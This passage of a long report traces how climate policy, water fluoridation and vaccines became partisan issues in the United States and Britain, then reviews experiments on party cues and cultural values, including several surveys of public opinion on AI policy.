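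Former Democratic vice president Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* may have contributed to such a reaction and widened the gap between the parties, but it did not start it. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity for global warming had already fallen from 52% in 2003 to 44% in March 2006, two months before the film came out.

In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. Even if they are right, the campaign could have worked indirectly through politicians, their staff and talk-show hosts, who read think-tank reports that few voters do. Egan and Mullin argue that industry's work with the conservative movement hardened Republican resistance to climate science and policy.

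*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) gives further evidence that political messages mattered. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. General distrust of science would not produce that pattern. The comparison cannot show which party's messages had the effect, though, because people who follow the news closely hear from both.

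These explanations are hard to rank, but they can be combined. Party coalitions and views on regulation best explain which side each party took. Cues from politicians best explain how the split spread to voters, and Merkley and Stecula make a good case that Republican voters were reacting to Democrats as well as following their own leaders.

### Britain's agreement and its end

The science was the same in Britain, but for many years its main parties competed to do more about climate change. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in 2005, took up environmental issues to improve his party's image. The Labour government's Climate Change Act, which set a legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050, passed the House of Commons in 2008 by 463 votes to 3. In 2019 a Conservative government tightened the target to net zero, meaning the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as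 it emitted. The Commons approved the change without a recorded vote.

The agreement has not lasted. In 2023 the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak delayed a ban on new gasoline and diesel cars. His successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, said in March 2025 that Britain could not reach net zero by 2050 without a serious fall in living standards, and in October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Reform UK, a right-wing party that was taking Conservative voters, already opposed the net zero target. The British case shows that a conservative party can support climate policy for more than fifteen years and still abandon it if a rival begins to win over its voters.

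### What the split did to policy

The last serious attempt to pass a broad climate law with votes from both parties was the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped national emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers, but more than one in six House Democrats voted against the bill, many of them from areas that depended on coal or heavy industry. It needed some Republican votes to pass the House, and it never had enough support to pass the Senate. Partisanship was therefore only part of the reason it failed. The bill might have passed if Democrats had been more united or had won over more Republicans.

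After that, Egan and Mullin write, federal climate policy depended largely on who was president. Obama limited carbon pollution from power plants and raised fuel economy standards without new legislation. Donald Trump reversed many of those policies, Joe Biden began restoring them on his first day in office, and Trump weakened limits on power plants and cars again in his second term. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and had left again by January 2026. Power plants can run for forty years, so their owners have little reason to change what they build because of a rule that may last only four.

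Many states filled some of the gap in the 1990s and early 2000s by passing laws to promote clean energy, often with Republican support. As the parties moved apart, several Republican-led states weakened those laws. But wind and solar power kept growing where they were profitable. In 2021 Texas added more than two and a half times as much clean-energy capacity as California, which came second.

By 2022 Democrats had stopped trying to recruit Republicans. They passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included large subsidies for clean energy, on party-line votes. They used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some tax and spending bills by a simple majority. Because the Senate was split 50–50, they needed every Democrat, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. Manchin won concessions that environmental justice groups opposed. Egan and Mullin called the act the most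 consequential American climate law to date. Polarization may even have helped it pass, since Democrats were now united enough to do without Republican votes.

In 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to cut many of those subsidies, with no Democratic votes. Egan and Mullin had suggested in 2023 that clean-energy firms and workers in Republican areas would give their representatives a reason to defend such spending. That incentive may have saved some provisions, but not most of them.

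Protecting against the effects of climate change is less partisan than cutting emissions, partly because politicians can support it without mentioning the cause. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, has committed billions of dollars to restoring wetlands and preparing for floods while blocking state and local efforts to cut emissions.

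## Fluoridation and vaccines, 1950 to 2026: opposition that changed sides

American politicians, and then their voters, took about thirty years to divide over climate policy. Opponents of fluoridated water and vaccines campaigned for even longer without winning over either party. After 2020, they found most of their political allies among Republicans. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a critic of both and a Democrat until 2023, became health secretary under Donald Trump in February 2025.

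### Fluoridation at the ballot box

Fluoridation means adding fluoride to public drinking water to reduce tooth decay. Grand Rapids, Michigan, began in 1945, and more than 1,300 American communities had tried it by 1956. Most dental and medical associations supported it. But voters rejected it in most referendums over several decades, according to Martin's *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (1989).

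Opponents said that dentists exaggerated the benefits and that fluoride might harm some people's health. They also called it compulsory medication, arguing that fluoride, unlike chlorine, treats the people who drink the water rather than the water itself.

Polls taken before a campaign often showed large majorities in favor of fluoridation, much as early polls did for GM labeling in California. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky suggested that the campaigns confused voters, who heard apparent experts contradict each other, could not tell which had more authority, and chose what looked like the safe option.

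For *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969), Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal collected information on how more than 700 cities had handled fluoridation. Cities where party politicians ran the government and residents had little direct say were the most likely to adopt it. Cities with nonpartisan governments were more likely to hold a referendum, and so to reject fluoridation. The researchers concluded that broad participation "spells defeat to fluoridation." Well-educated communities had the most trouble with fluoridation, which counts against a theory popular at the time, that opposition came from powerless people striking at authority.

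Opponents could force a referendum more easily in cities where they were already strong, so simply comparing cities that voted with cities that didn't exaggerates the effect of voting. The drop in support between early polls and election day is better evidence that public campaigns hurt fluoridation.

Most early votes on fluoridation failed, but supporters may have done better since. The American Dental Association, which campaigns for fluoridation, says in *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) that supporters win more votes than they lose.

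Party politicians in the 1950s and 1960s therefore tended to keep fluoridation out of politics. Researchers found some early signs of a link between people's political views and their views on fluoridation, but Martin notes that these did not hold up. British opponents were just as politically mixed. *Legal mobilization and anti-fluoridation campaigning in post-war Britain* describes an alliance between a Labour peer who championed natural food and a Conservative member of Parliament who called fluoridation "the worst act of collectivism one can consider".

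### The John Birch Society and the quiet decades

The best-known American opponents were on the far right. Robert Welch founded the John Birch Society in 1958 to fight communism, and its members campaigned against fluoridation as an abuse of government power. The dispute was already almost a decade old. In 1955 the Keep America Committee, a Los Angeles group, had attacked fluoridated water, the polio vaccine and mental health programs together as communist plots.

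The John Birch Society gave the campaign against fluoridation volunteers and publicity, but not the support of the Republican Party. By the early 1960s, leading conservatives were trying to distance themselves from the Society's founder, Robert Welch. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged general starts a nuclear war because he believes fluoridation is a communist conspiracy. The association with extremists probably made it easier for politicians of both parties to ignore opponents with more ordinary objections.

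For the next half century, fluoridation was mostly a local issue that drew little national attention. By 2020, about 73% of Americans on public water systems received fluoridated water, according to Route Fifty's *Fluoride in public water has slashed tooth decay* (2024). At least a dozen states required larger communities to add fluoride, including California, Illinois and Minnesota but also Georgia, Kentucky, Mississippi and South Dakota.

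Opponents of fluoridation could still win in places where Republicans rarely do. The city council of Portland, Oregon, voted 5 to 0 for fluoridation in 2012, but opponents forced a referendum. Reason's *Portland, Ore., Votes Against Water Fluoridation* reported that supporters raised three times as much money as opponents and lost by 60% to 40%. It was the city's fourth rejection of fluoridation since 1956. Opposition there seems to have come more from libertarians and environmentalists than from the political center.

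### The bans in Utah and Florida

Republican legislators in several states took up the cause before Kennedy had any power over health policy. By March 2024 lawmakers in Georgia, Kentucky and Nebraska had filed bills to end their states' fluoridation mandates. Opponents then gained two new arguments. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride exposure above 1.5 milligrams per liter was associated with lower IQ in children. It did not determine whether the 0.7 milligrams recommended in the United States had any such effect. A month later Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled that 0.7 milligrams posed an unreasonable risk and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act.

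Utah's governor signed the first statewide ban on fluoridation in March 2025. The ban's Republican sponsor acknowledged that fluoride has benefits but said the issue was "individual choice," according to Fortune (2025). Only 66 of the 484 Utah water systems that reported data were adding fluoride, including Salt Lake City's. Florida followed in May, after its House voted 88 to 27 for a ban. KFF Health News' *Florida Set To Ban Fluoride In Public Drinking Water* reported that Governor Ron DeSantis likened fluoridation to "forced medication."

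In the 1950s, opponents argued against compulsion by asking for local votes, which they usually won. Utah had required such a vote before a community could fluoridate. Seventy years later, opponents used the same argument to support the new law, which took the choice away from voters and councils.

This created a problem for Republicans who also believed in local control. A committee of Tennessee's heavily Republican Senate rejected a statewide ban by 6 votes to 3 in 2025 and by 5 to 4 in March 2026. Azimipour (2026), a dental hygienist who testified against the bill, describes a senator who praised its sponsor and did not dispute the sponsor's scientific claims, but thought local governments should decide. In Kentucky, where the state requires fluoridation, opponents of fluoridation were the ones who appealed to local control. They presented their bill as a way to let communities choose,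 according to the CareQuest Institute, a nonprofit that promotes oral health.

Legislators proposed bans in at least 19 other states in 2025, by ProPublica's count, and in more states the next year. But when the CareQuest Institute (2026) updated its summary in August 2026, it still listed only Utah and Florida as having enacted bans. In *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, published on December 1 in the John Birch Society's magazine, *The New American*, Terrell (2026) complained that dental and public health groups had weakened or killed much of the legislation. The magazine had good reason to report any progress, so this complaint is fairly good evidence that the campaign had slowed in the legislatures.

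Opponents have had more success with officials who can act alone. Oklahoma's governor ordered state agencies to stop promoting fluoridation in 2025, and the Texas comptroller, Don Huffines, announced a review of it in October 2026 (Rykowski 2026, *Texas Comptroller to Review Fluoridation*). Some local governments have also stopped fluoridating their water. Davie County, North Carolina, stopped in August 2026 after conflict in the Middle East disrupted fluoride supplies, though county officials also favored individual choice (Blythe 2026, *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems*). In Connecticut, by contrast, Democratic governor Ned Lamont signed a law to keep fluoride at existing levels.

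### Federal fluoride policy

Kennedy cannot order communities to stop fluoridating their water. In April 2025 he said he would tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to stop recommending fluoridation. Sixteen months later, an announcement by the EPA (2026) still gave the CDC's recommended level as 0.7 milligrams per liter. By then the administration had eliminated the CDC's oral health division, and the Food and Drug Administration had moved to restrict fluoride supplements for children. Utah's legislators had offered those supplements as the alternative to fluoridated water.

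The EPA limits fluoride in drinking water to 4 milligrams per liter. Its next review of the evidence was not due until 2030, but the agency began early and in August 2026 published the method it will use. It had not yet proposed a new limit.

The administration meanwhile kept fighting Judge Chen's ruling, although Kennedy largely shared the judge's view of the risk. The plaintiffs included Food & Water Watch, an environmental group on the left. In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the ruling because Chen had insisted on waiting for evidence that neither side had asked to present. They did not consider whether fluoride was harmful, and told Chen to decide the case again on the record of the first trial, in 2020. The plaintiffs then got an extension until October 18 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

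All this is evidence that elites have polarized, but it is less clear that voters have. In a July 2025 survey of 1,114 adults, reported in the CareQuest Institute's *Majority of Americans Support Community Water Fluoridation*, only 6% wanted every community to ban fluoridation. That figure may be somewhat low because a supporter of fluoridation paid for the survey, but statewide bans still do not seem to have been a response to strong public demand.

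### Vaccines before the pandemic

Americans welcomed the polio vaccine in the 1950s without dividing by party, and by the early 1980s every state required children to have certain vaccines before starting school. The table shows how opinion changed. The last figures come from KFF, a health policy research organization, and the others from Pew.

| View or behavior | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
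|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines should be required | Pew 2009 | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| | Pew 2014 | 65% | 76% | 11 |
| Measles vaccine should be required for public school | Pew 2019 | 79% | 86% | 7 |
| | Pew 2023 | 57% | 85% | 28 |
| Would get a COVID-19 vaccine if one were available that day | Pew, September 2020 | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| Had received a COVID-19 vaccine | KFF, September 2021 | 58% | 90% | 32 |

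Before 2020, Republicans and Democrats differed little in their attitudes toward vaccines and even less in their behavior. Polls cited by Motta (2023) in *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* found that they got vaccinated at roughly equal rates. Parents who refused vaccines included religious conservatives and wealthy liberals who preferred natural remedies.

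Politicians had already begun to disagree about mandates, though not always along party lines. In June 2006 the federal government approved a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer. Merck, the manufacturer, lobbied states to require the vaccine for schoolgirls, and legislators in about two dozen states proposed doing so. In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered that girls entering sixth grade get the vaccine, but let parents opt out.

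The Republican legislature overturned Perry's order that spring. Religious conservatives objected that the mandate interfered with parents' authority and might encourage sex. Other critics distrusted Merck's lobbying or thought the vaccine was too new. Virginia's Republican legislature and Democratic governor adopted a requirement, as did the District of Columbia, but most states never have. When Perry ran for president in 2011, Republican rivals attacked the order, and he called it a mistake. Researchers also ran experiments on how people's values affect their view of the HPV vaccine's risks.

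After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, California passed a law in 2015 that stopped parents from refusing school vaccines because of personal beliefs. Democrats supplied most of the votes, though Robert F. Kennedy Jr., still a Democrat, campaigned against the law. Democratic legislators in the state thus backed stricter mandates five years before the pandemic, but most Republican voters still supported school requirements at the time.

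### COVID-19 uptake and deaths

A partisan gap on COVID-19 vaccines appeared before any vaccine existed. *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* surveyed the same Americans repeatedly between March and August 2020 and scored their attitudes toward a future vaccine from 1 to 7. In March, Democrats averaged 5.39 and Republicans 4.57. Over the next five months, Republicans became less favorable, while Democrats showed no clear trend. Few people change party in so short a time, so most of the decline must have come from Republicans changing their minds.

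The study also covered vaccines in general. Democrats started with an average of 5.83 and Republicans with 5.17, and both averages then fell, more steeply among Republicans. The initial gap, about half a standard deviation, is larger than the Pew figures might suggest. But both averages were well above the midpoint, and a yes-or-no question about mandates can hide differences in enthusiasm among people who give the same answer.

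Estimates of the partisan gap varied with the question. In September 2020, while clinical trials were still unfinished, Pew found a 14-point gap when it asked whether people would get a COVID-19 vaccine if one were available that day. Another survey that month found that 80% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would accept a vaccine, according to *A Social Cognitive Theory Approach to Understanding Parental Attitudes and Intentions*.

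Some Democrats were also wary of the vaccine Trump was promising before the election. Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, said in October 2020 that she would take one if doctors recommended it but not on Trump's word alone. After Joe Biden became president, a Democratic administration was urging people to get vaccinated. Vaccine refusal was already higher in states that voted for Trump, and *Politics in Public Health* found that this link grew stronger in the month after Biden's inauguration, with its coefficient rising from 0.15 to 0.21.

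The difference in vaccination rates between safe Democratic and safe Republican counties widened after spring 2021, according to *Behind political affiliation*. All adults became eligible that April, so from then on the difference depended more on willingness and less on supply.

Death rates among Republicans and Democrats diverged soon afterward. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz matched about 538,000 deaths to 2017 voter registrations and calculated how far each party's deaths exceeded the number expected from 2019 data. The parties' excess death rates differed little before May 2021, but from then until the end of the year the Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points higher.

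The researchers used party registrations from before the pandemic, so people changing party over COVID-19 cannot explain the result. The researchers did not know who had been vaccinated, and Republicans may also have taken fewer other precautions. But the gap opened only once vaccines were widely available, and it was larger in counties where fewer people were vaccinated, so differences in vaccination are the most likely main cause.

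### Mandates and party cues

In September 2021 Biden announced that companies with at least 100 workers would have to require vaccination or regular testing. Republican politicians could now oppose the government's mandate without disputing the science. The next month Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had been vaccinated and recommended the shots, barred all employers in the state from requiring them. The Supreme Court blocked Biden's rule for large employers in January 2022 but let a separate mandate for health workers stand. Several Republican-led states passed limits on mandates.

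Mandates cannot have started the divide, since the 32-point gap in uptake already existed in the month Biden announced the rule. Compulsion alone is also not enough to divide the parties. Fluoridation had been compulsory since 1945 for anyone whose tap water was treated, and school vaccine requirements had covered the whole country for decades. During the pandemic, Republican politicians and conservative media began to treat compulsory medicine as a question of government power. Once many Republicans saw it that way, the same objection applied to older programs they had accepted.

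Party leaders could not easily reverse the effect of the cues they had given. Trump's administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development, although *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes* describes his endorsements of vaccination as tepid. When he recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. Trump had led Republican voters to a new position on trade, but some of his most committed supporters rejected his advice on vaccines.

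Kennedy's change of party fits Karol's account of coalitions. He sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2023, left to run as an independent, and endorsed Trump in August 2024. He brought voters who distrusted drug companies and food additives, many with no previous tie to the Republicans. The Senate confirmed him as health secretary by 52 votes to 48. Mitch McConnell, who had polio as a child, was the only Republican to vote against him.

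### Childhood vaccines and mRNA research

Between 2019 and 2023, Republican support for requiring the measles vaccine in public schools fell by 22 points, while Democratic support hardly changed. Some of the fall may reflect skeptics like Kennedy moving toward the Republicans, since Pew did not follow the same people. But support among all Americans also fell, from 82% to 70%, which people changing party could not have caused on its own. Many people must have changed their minds, and most of them were probably Republicans.

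The share of kindergartners who had received the vaccine fell from about 95% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, while the share with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from 2.5% to 3.6%. Missed appointments during the pandemic may explain some of the early decline, but not the continued rise in exemptions.

Federal agencies changed faster than public opinion. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In August his department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. The most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States were based on mRNA, and Trump's first administration had helped pay for them five years earlier. Republican legislators in several states proposed bans or moratoriums on mRNA vaccines.

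States' vaccine policies then began to diverge. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations. That month Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced a plan to end all of the state's school vaccine requirements. The plan went further than most Republican voters seemed to want, since 57% of them had told Pew two years earlier that public schools should require the measles vaccine.

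## Experiments on what makes opinion split by party, 2007 to 2026

Leaders' statements, news coverage and party coalitions were all changing when opinion on climate change and vaccines split by party. Experiments can separate these possible causes by randomly assigning people to see different messages and comparing their answers. Some experiments have tested how people's values affect their reactions to an unfamiliar risk, and others have tested how people respond to learning where a party stands. Only a few of these experiments have been about AI.

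### Balanced information and cultural values

In the mid-2000s few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a meter across. In polls, those who said they did were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, so some researchers expected support to grow as more people learned about it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues tested this idea in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They measured the values of about 1,850 Americans on two scales, hierarchical to egalitarian and individualist to communitarian. Only some participants then read balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits.

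Hierarchical individualists who read the information became more likely to think the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed the risks, while egalitarian communitarians became more likely to think the risks outweighed the benefits. Kahan calls this cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. This tendency also explains the earlier polls, because people who said they knew about nanotechnology tended to be hierarchical individualists. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier working paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2007), had reported that opinion divided along political as well as cultural lines.

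But nanotechnology never became a party issue. Most people never read about its risks, and no party or large organization made it a cause. The experiment shows that an unfamiliar technology can divide people by their values, but it doesn't show how often this happens outside an experiment.

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), Kahan and colleagues studied a vaccine that politicians were already arguing about. Some of the 1,500 American participants read balanced arguments about requiring it for schoolgirls, which again increased disagreement between people with different values. Others read the same arguments attributed to fictional experts, whose photographs and invented publications hinted at their values. Disagreement grew when each expert took the side that people who shared the expert's values would expect, and shrank when the experts swapped sides.

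*Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (Kahan and colleagues, 2017) examined why most risks never divide people, a question the nanotechnology research had left open. Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, and Americans with different values did not disagree about it after reading neutral information. When an article linked Zika to climate change, egalitarian communitarians reacted with more concern than hierarchical individualists. When an article linked it to illegal immigration, hierarchical individualists were the more concerned group. So the same danger can alarm either side, depending on which older dispute people connect it with. People likewise divided over embryonic stem cells along the lines of the existing dispute over abortion.

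These experiments measured reactions to a single text, usually minutes after people read it. Outside an experiment, people choose what they read and also hear replies from the other side, so the effects could be larger or smaller.

### Party cues

Party cues can also change how much weight people give to arguments. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) asked Americans about offshore oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. The experiment varied the strength of each side's arguments, whether participants learned the parties' positions, and whether the text described the parties as close together or far apart.

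Participants who saw no party positions generally sided with the stronger argument. Those who read that the parties were far apart tended to follow their own party, even when its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in their opinions. If this applies to AI, news coverage that presents it as a fight between the parties could make voters less responsive to evidence about the technology.

Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, tested whether Republicans were loyal to conservative policies or to their leader. The two usually go together, which makes them hard to separate, but Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on several issues. Barber and Pope told some people that Trump supported the liberal version of a policy, told others that he supported the conservative version, and did not mention him to the rest. Many Republicans moved toward whichever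 version they were told he supported. This was most likely among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics.

The finding about people with little knowledge is consistent with Zaller's model, because Barber and Pope gave the cue to everyone in a treatment group, including people who would normally have missed it. Well-informed participants may also have known Trump's position already, in which case the cue would have had less effect on them. Trump is an unusually influential party leader, so the result may not apply to other leaders. His statements on AI have also been inconsistent, so researchers could repeat the experiment with AI bills.

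*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, based on a survey that interviewed the same people twice, found that party cues had less effect on those who already considered an issue important. The difference was greatest when the cue went against what the party usually stands for. AI has had low salience for most voters, so party leaders should have more room to change opinions on it.

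The effect of a party cue also depends heavily on the issue. *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (Tappin 2023) reanalyzed earlier experiments and reported a new one on 34 American policy issues. The choice of issue alone plausibly caused cue effects to vary one-third to two-thirds as much as they do across published studies.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a party cue moves opinion by 6 percentage points on the average issue, and the effects on different issues have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie in this range:

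6 ± 1.96 × 4 = −1.8 to 13.8 points

A researcher who tested only one issue might conclude that party cues have no effect, or that their effect is more than twice its usual size. In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) therefore recommend drawing many topics at random from a defined list. By that standard, an experiment on one AI bill is weak evidence about AI policy in general.

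Party cues also seem weaker in realistic settings. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, prepared two versions of each of 70 news articles about political proposals, one with the party cues and one without. In surveys of 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects. Real articles contain more information about the policy than the short descriptions in most experiments, and their cues are less obvious.

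*Do voters follow?* tracked Norwegians through four rounds of interviews while their government was proposing a ban on street begging in 2014. Party cues changed voters' opinions only modestly, and when a party changed its position, its supporters did not automatically change theirs. Supporters of different parties mostly moved in the same direction. Norway has several parties and less hostility between them than the United States, so American voters might have followed their parties more closely.

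### Can it be reasonable to follow a cue?

People who follow party cues may have good reasons. Someone without time to read a long bill may know that one party usually shares their values and that its staff have read the bill. In that case, the party's endorsement is better evidence than a guess. Few voters can judge a dispute about how to test an advanced AI system, so a party they trust may be one of their better guides.

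If people use party cues as a substitute for information, they should rely on them less when they learn what a policy would do. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tested this in two large experiments. Information about the policy weakened the effect of party cues, but thinking harder did not. This counts against the view that people follow their party because they are too lazy to think, but it does not prove that they judged the policy on its merits. As the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* notes, some people may have used the details to work out which position their own social group would favor.

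Other results are harder to defend as reasonable. A conservative who accepts a liberal policy because Trump supports it, and would have accepted the opposite policy if he had supported that, is not using Trump's endorsement to find policies that fit conservative principles. Participants who grew more confident while relying less on the arguments were also not just making the best of limited information.

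Cues can also make people unwilling to accept accurate information from the other party. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, a preprint from August 2026, corrections of vaccine misinformation reduced people's belief that vaccines were harmful, but only when the source belonged to their own party. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. If AI becomes a party issue, warnings or reassurances about it may persuade only supporters of the party that gives them.

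### Arguments about AI without a party label

The largest of these AI experiments tested political arguments rather than party cues. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy). They published the results in March 2026 in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read a different short statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI, and the fourth read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised not to let "misplaced fears" stop technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the effects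 uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

Among participants who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People who read the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answer. But when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups' policy views.

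To measure political mobilization, the researchers asked whether participants would sign an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on the website Change.org. Of those who had read no statement, 45% said they would sign one. The table shows how much each statement changed willingness to sign any petition, in percentage points.

| Statement | All countries | United States | Germany | Italy |
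|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −3.0 | −5.1 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Balanced | −3.5 | −5.1 | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Only the optimistic and balanced statements had the effect described in the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles the message of technology opposition, made no clear difference. Each country's figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the reductions are statistically clear only in the United States. The differences between countries are not statistically clear.

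The pessimistic statement did mobilize some people. Participants over 65 who read it were 6.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition and 7.7 points more likely to choose the pessimistic one. It had similar effects on people outside employment, education and training. A campaign against AI would not need to mobilize everyone, but Battiston and colleagues compared many subgroups, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

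Willingness to sign is also a weak measure of political action. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on the website, and the researchers could not tell which statement those people had read.

The statements generally brought opposing views closer together. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among initial pessimists, and the other two increased concern about job losses mostly among initial optimists. Among those willing to sign a petition, the share choosing the balanced one rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 points after the balanced one.

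This seems to conflict with the nanotechnology experiment, in which balanced information made people's opinions diverge. Battiston and colleagues also measured cultural values, which allows a rough comparison. After the balanced statement, support for the optimistic petition fell by 2.4 points among individualists and 2.6 points among egalitarians. If opinion on AI were dividing as opinion on nanotechnology did, support should have risen among individualists. The comparison is imperfect because the values come from different scales and many people are both individualist and egalitarian. The statement also promised policies to satisfy both sides, whereas Kahan and colleagues only listed risks and benefits.

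Battiston and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why parties have avoided AI. A party that takes an extreme position would be addressing a fairly moderate public, and nobody yet knows who the long-term winners and losers will be. But their fictitious politician had no party, so participants could respond only to the argument. Druckman and colleagues found that arguments work best when people do not see the parties as far apart. Battiston and colleagues also defined polarization as a split between optimists and pessimists, not between parties' supporters. They found no significant differences in how the statements affected left-wing and right-wing participants, but labeling the politician a Republican or Democrat might have created some.

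The survey's timing and subject also limit the conclusion. It ended just before the 2024 American election, when neither party had said much about AI, and its statements were about jobs rather than the severe harms that AI safety policy is meant to prevent.

### Party labels and AI

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment with 2,142 people that varied both the message and whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. The message changed views on policy, but the messenger made little difference. Neither messenger had a party label, so the experiment does not show that politicians would have as little influence.

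*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) used party labels to test whether people excuse their own party's use of AI, not whether they adopt its position on AI policy. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others read about similar uses by Republicans. People strongly disliked these uses, but did not think much less of the party responsible. Across the experiment's groups, 41% of the 1,477 Republicans agreed that the development and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately for the time being. Many had just read about AI deception, which may have raised that figure.

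Partisan suspicion can also extend to the technology itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a misconception about economic policy with ChatGPT over three rounds. They first told some participants that the chatbot was biased against their party. This warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. A politician who accuses an AI company of bias could therefore make supporters trust its products less without taking a position on regulation. The experiment did not test whether such distrust increases support for regulation.

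Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) came closer to a test of party cues on AI policy. Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about a bill that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, naming Sanders reduced support from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

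The drop among Republicans fits Merkley and Stecula's finding that cues from Democrats made Republicans more skeptical about climate change, since Sanders, though an independent, has run for the Democratic presidential nomination. But the evidence is not strong. If each half of the sample included about 280 Republicans, the margin of error on the 11-point difference would be about 8 points before accounting for weighting and nearly 10 after. The 5-point drop among all adults is within its margin of error once weighting is included.

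Support also fell by 12 points among people under 30, from 81% to 69%, although Sanders has long been popular with young voters. That result suggests chance may explain part of the differences within smaller groups. Verasight did not report how Sanders's name affected Democrats, so the experiment cannot show whether his name widened the partisan gap.

The bill was also an unusual choice for testing how a politician's name affects opinion on AI. Public ownership of company stock is close to what Sanders has advocated for other industries, so his name may have led Republicans to see the proposal as socialism rather than AI policy. Verasight did not attach a politician's name to its questions about safety testing, on which Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. A better test would attach Republican and Democratic names to several AI safety proposals and compare the effects, as Tappin did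 across 34 other issues.

A further trial concerns economic and cultural identity rather than party identity. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a plan to recruit 600 to 800 people and ask some to reflect on their economic group, some on their cultural group and others on neither. Participants would then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI, and answer questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. In September 2026 the registry listed the trial as still in development, with data collection due to end on November 1. Wang calculated that even with 800 participants, the trial could reliably detect a difference between the economic and cultural groups' responses only if it were at least about half a standard deviation. The trial would probably miss a smaller difference, which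 could still matter in a close election.

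## AI policy in the United States, 2017 to 2025: from agreement to first disputes

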